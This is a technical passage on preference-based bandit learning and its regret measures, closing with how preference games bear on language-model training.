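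If one item beats all the others, the learner should find it and show it to everyone. But preferences can be circular, as when 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Every item then loses to another, and only an equal mixture of the three is safe. Saha and Krishnamurthy therefore measure the learner by its best-response regret, which adds up how much the best rival could win on average in each round against the learner's two strategies. They stress that this must be an average over the learner's random choices. If regret were computed from the items actually drawn, it would be of order $T$ in a game like this one, whatever the learner did.

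This regret is at most half the duality gap in each round, so Zhang's theorem implies a best-response regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms. An optimistic method that Saha and Krishnamurthy adapted from research on Markov games achieves $d\sqrt T$. They also state that two copies of Exp3 playing each other achieve $\sqrt{dT}$. But the usual proof for Exp3 compares the learner with a fixed mixture of items, not with the best rival in each round. Two copies can circle the equilibrium without getting closer, and the best rival could then win in most rounds.

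Preferences usually also depend on the person and the query. Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm predicts preferences from this information with a regression model, and its best-response regret grows like $\sqrt T$ when the model class is finite and contains the truth. Their analysis gives no guarantee for individual rounds. Hait and colleagues note that a 2025 method by Saha and Robert Schapire extends FALCON to this setting, but only under a strong assumption about the preferences. In the simpler problem without information about the person or query, that assumption holds only in some of the games with a pure equilibrium.

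Researchers also use preference games to train language models, with people or other models comparing two responses to the same prompt. The actions are all possible responses, which makes $d$ so large that even a gap of order $\sqrt{d/t}$ is useless in practice unless the learner can generalise from one response to another.
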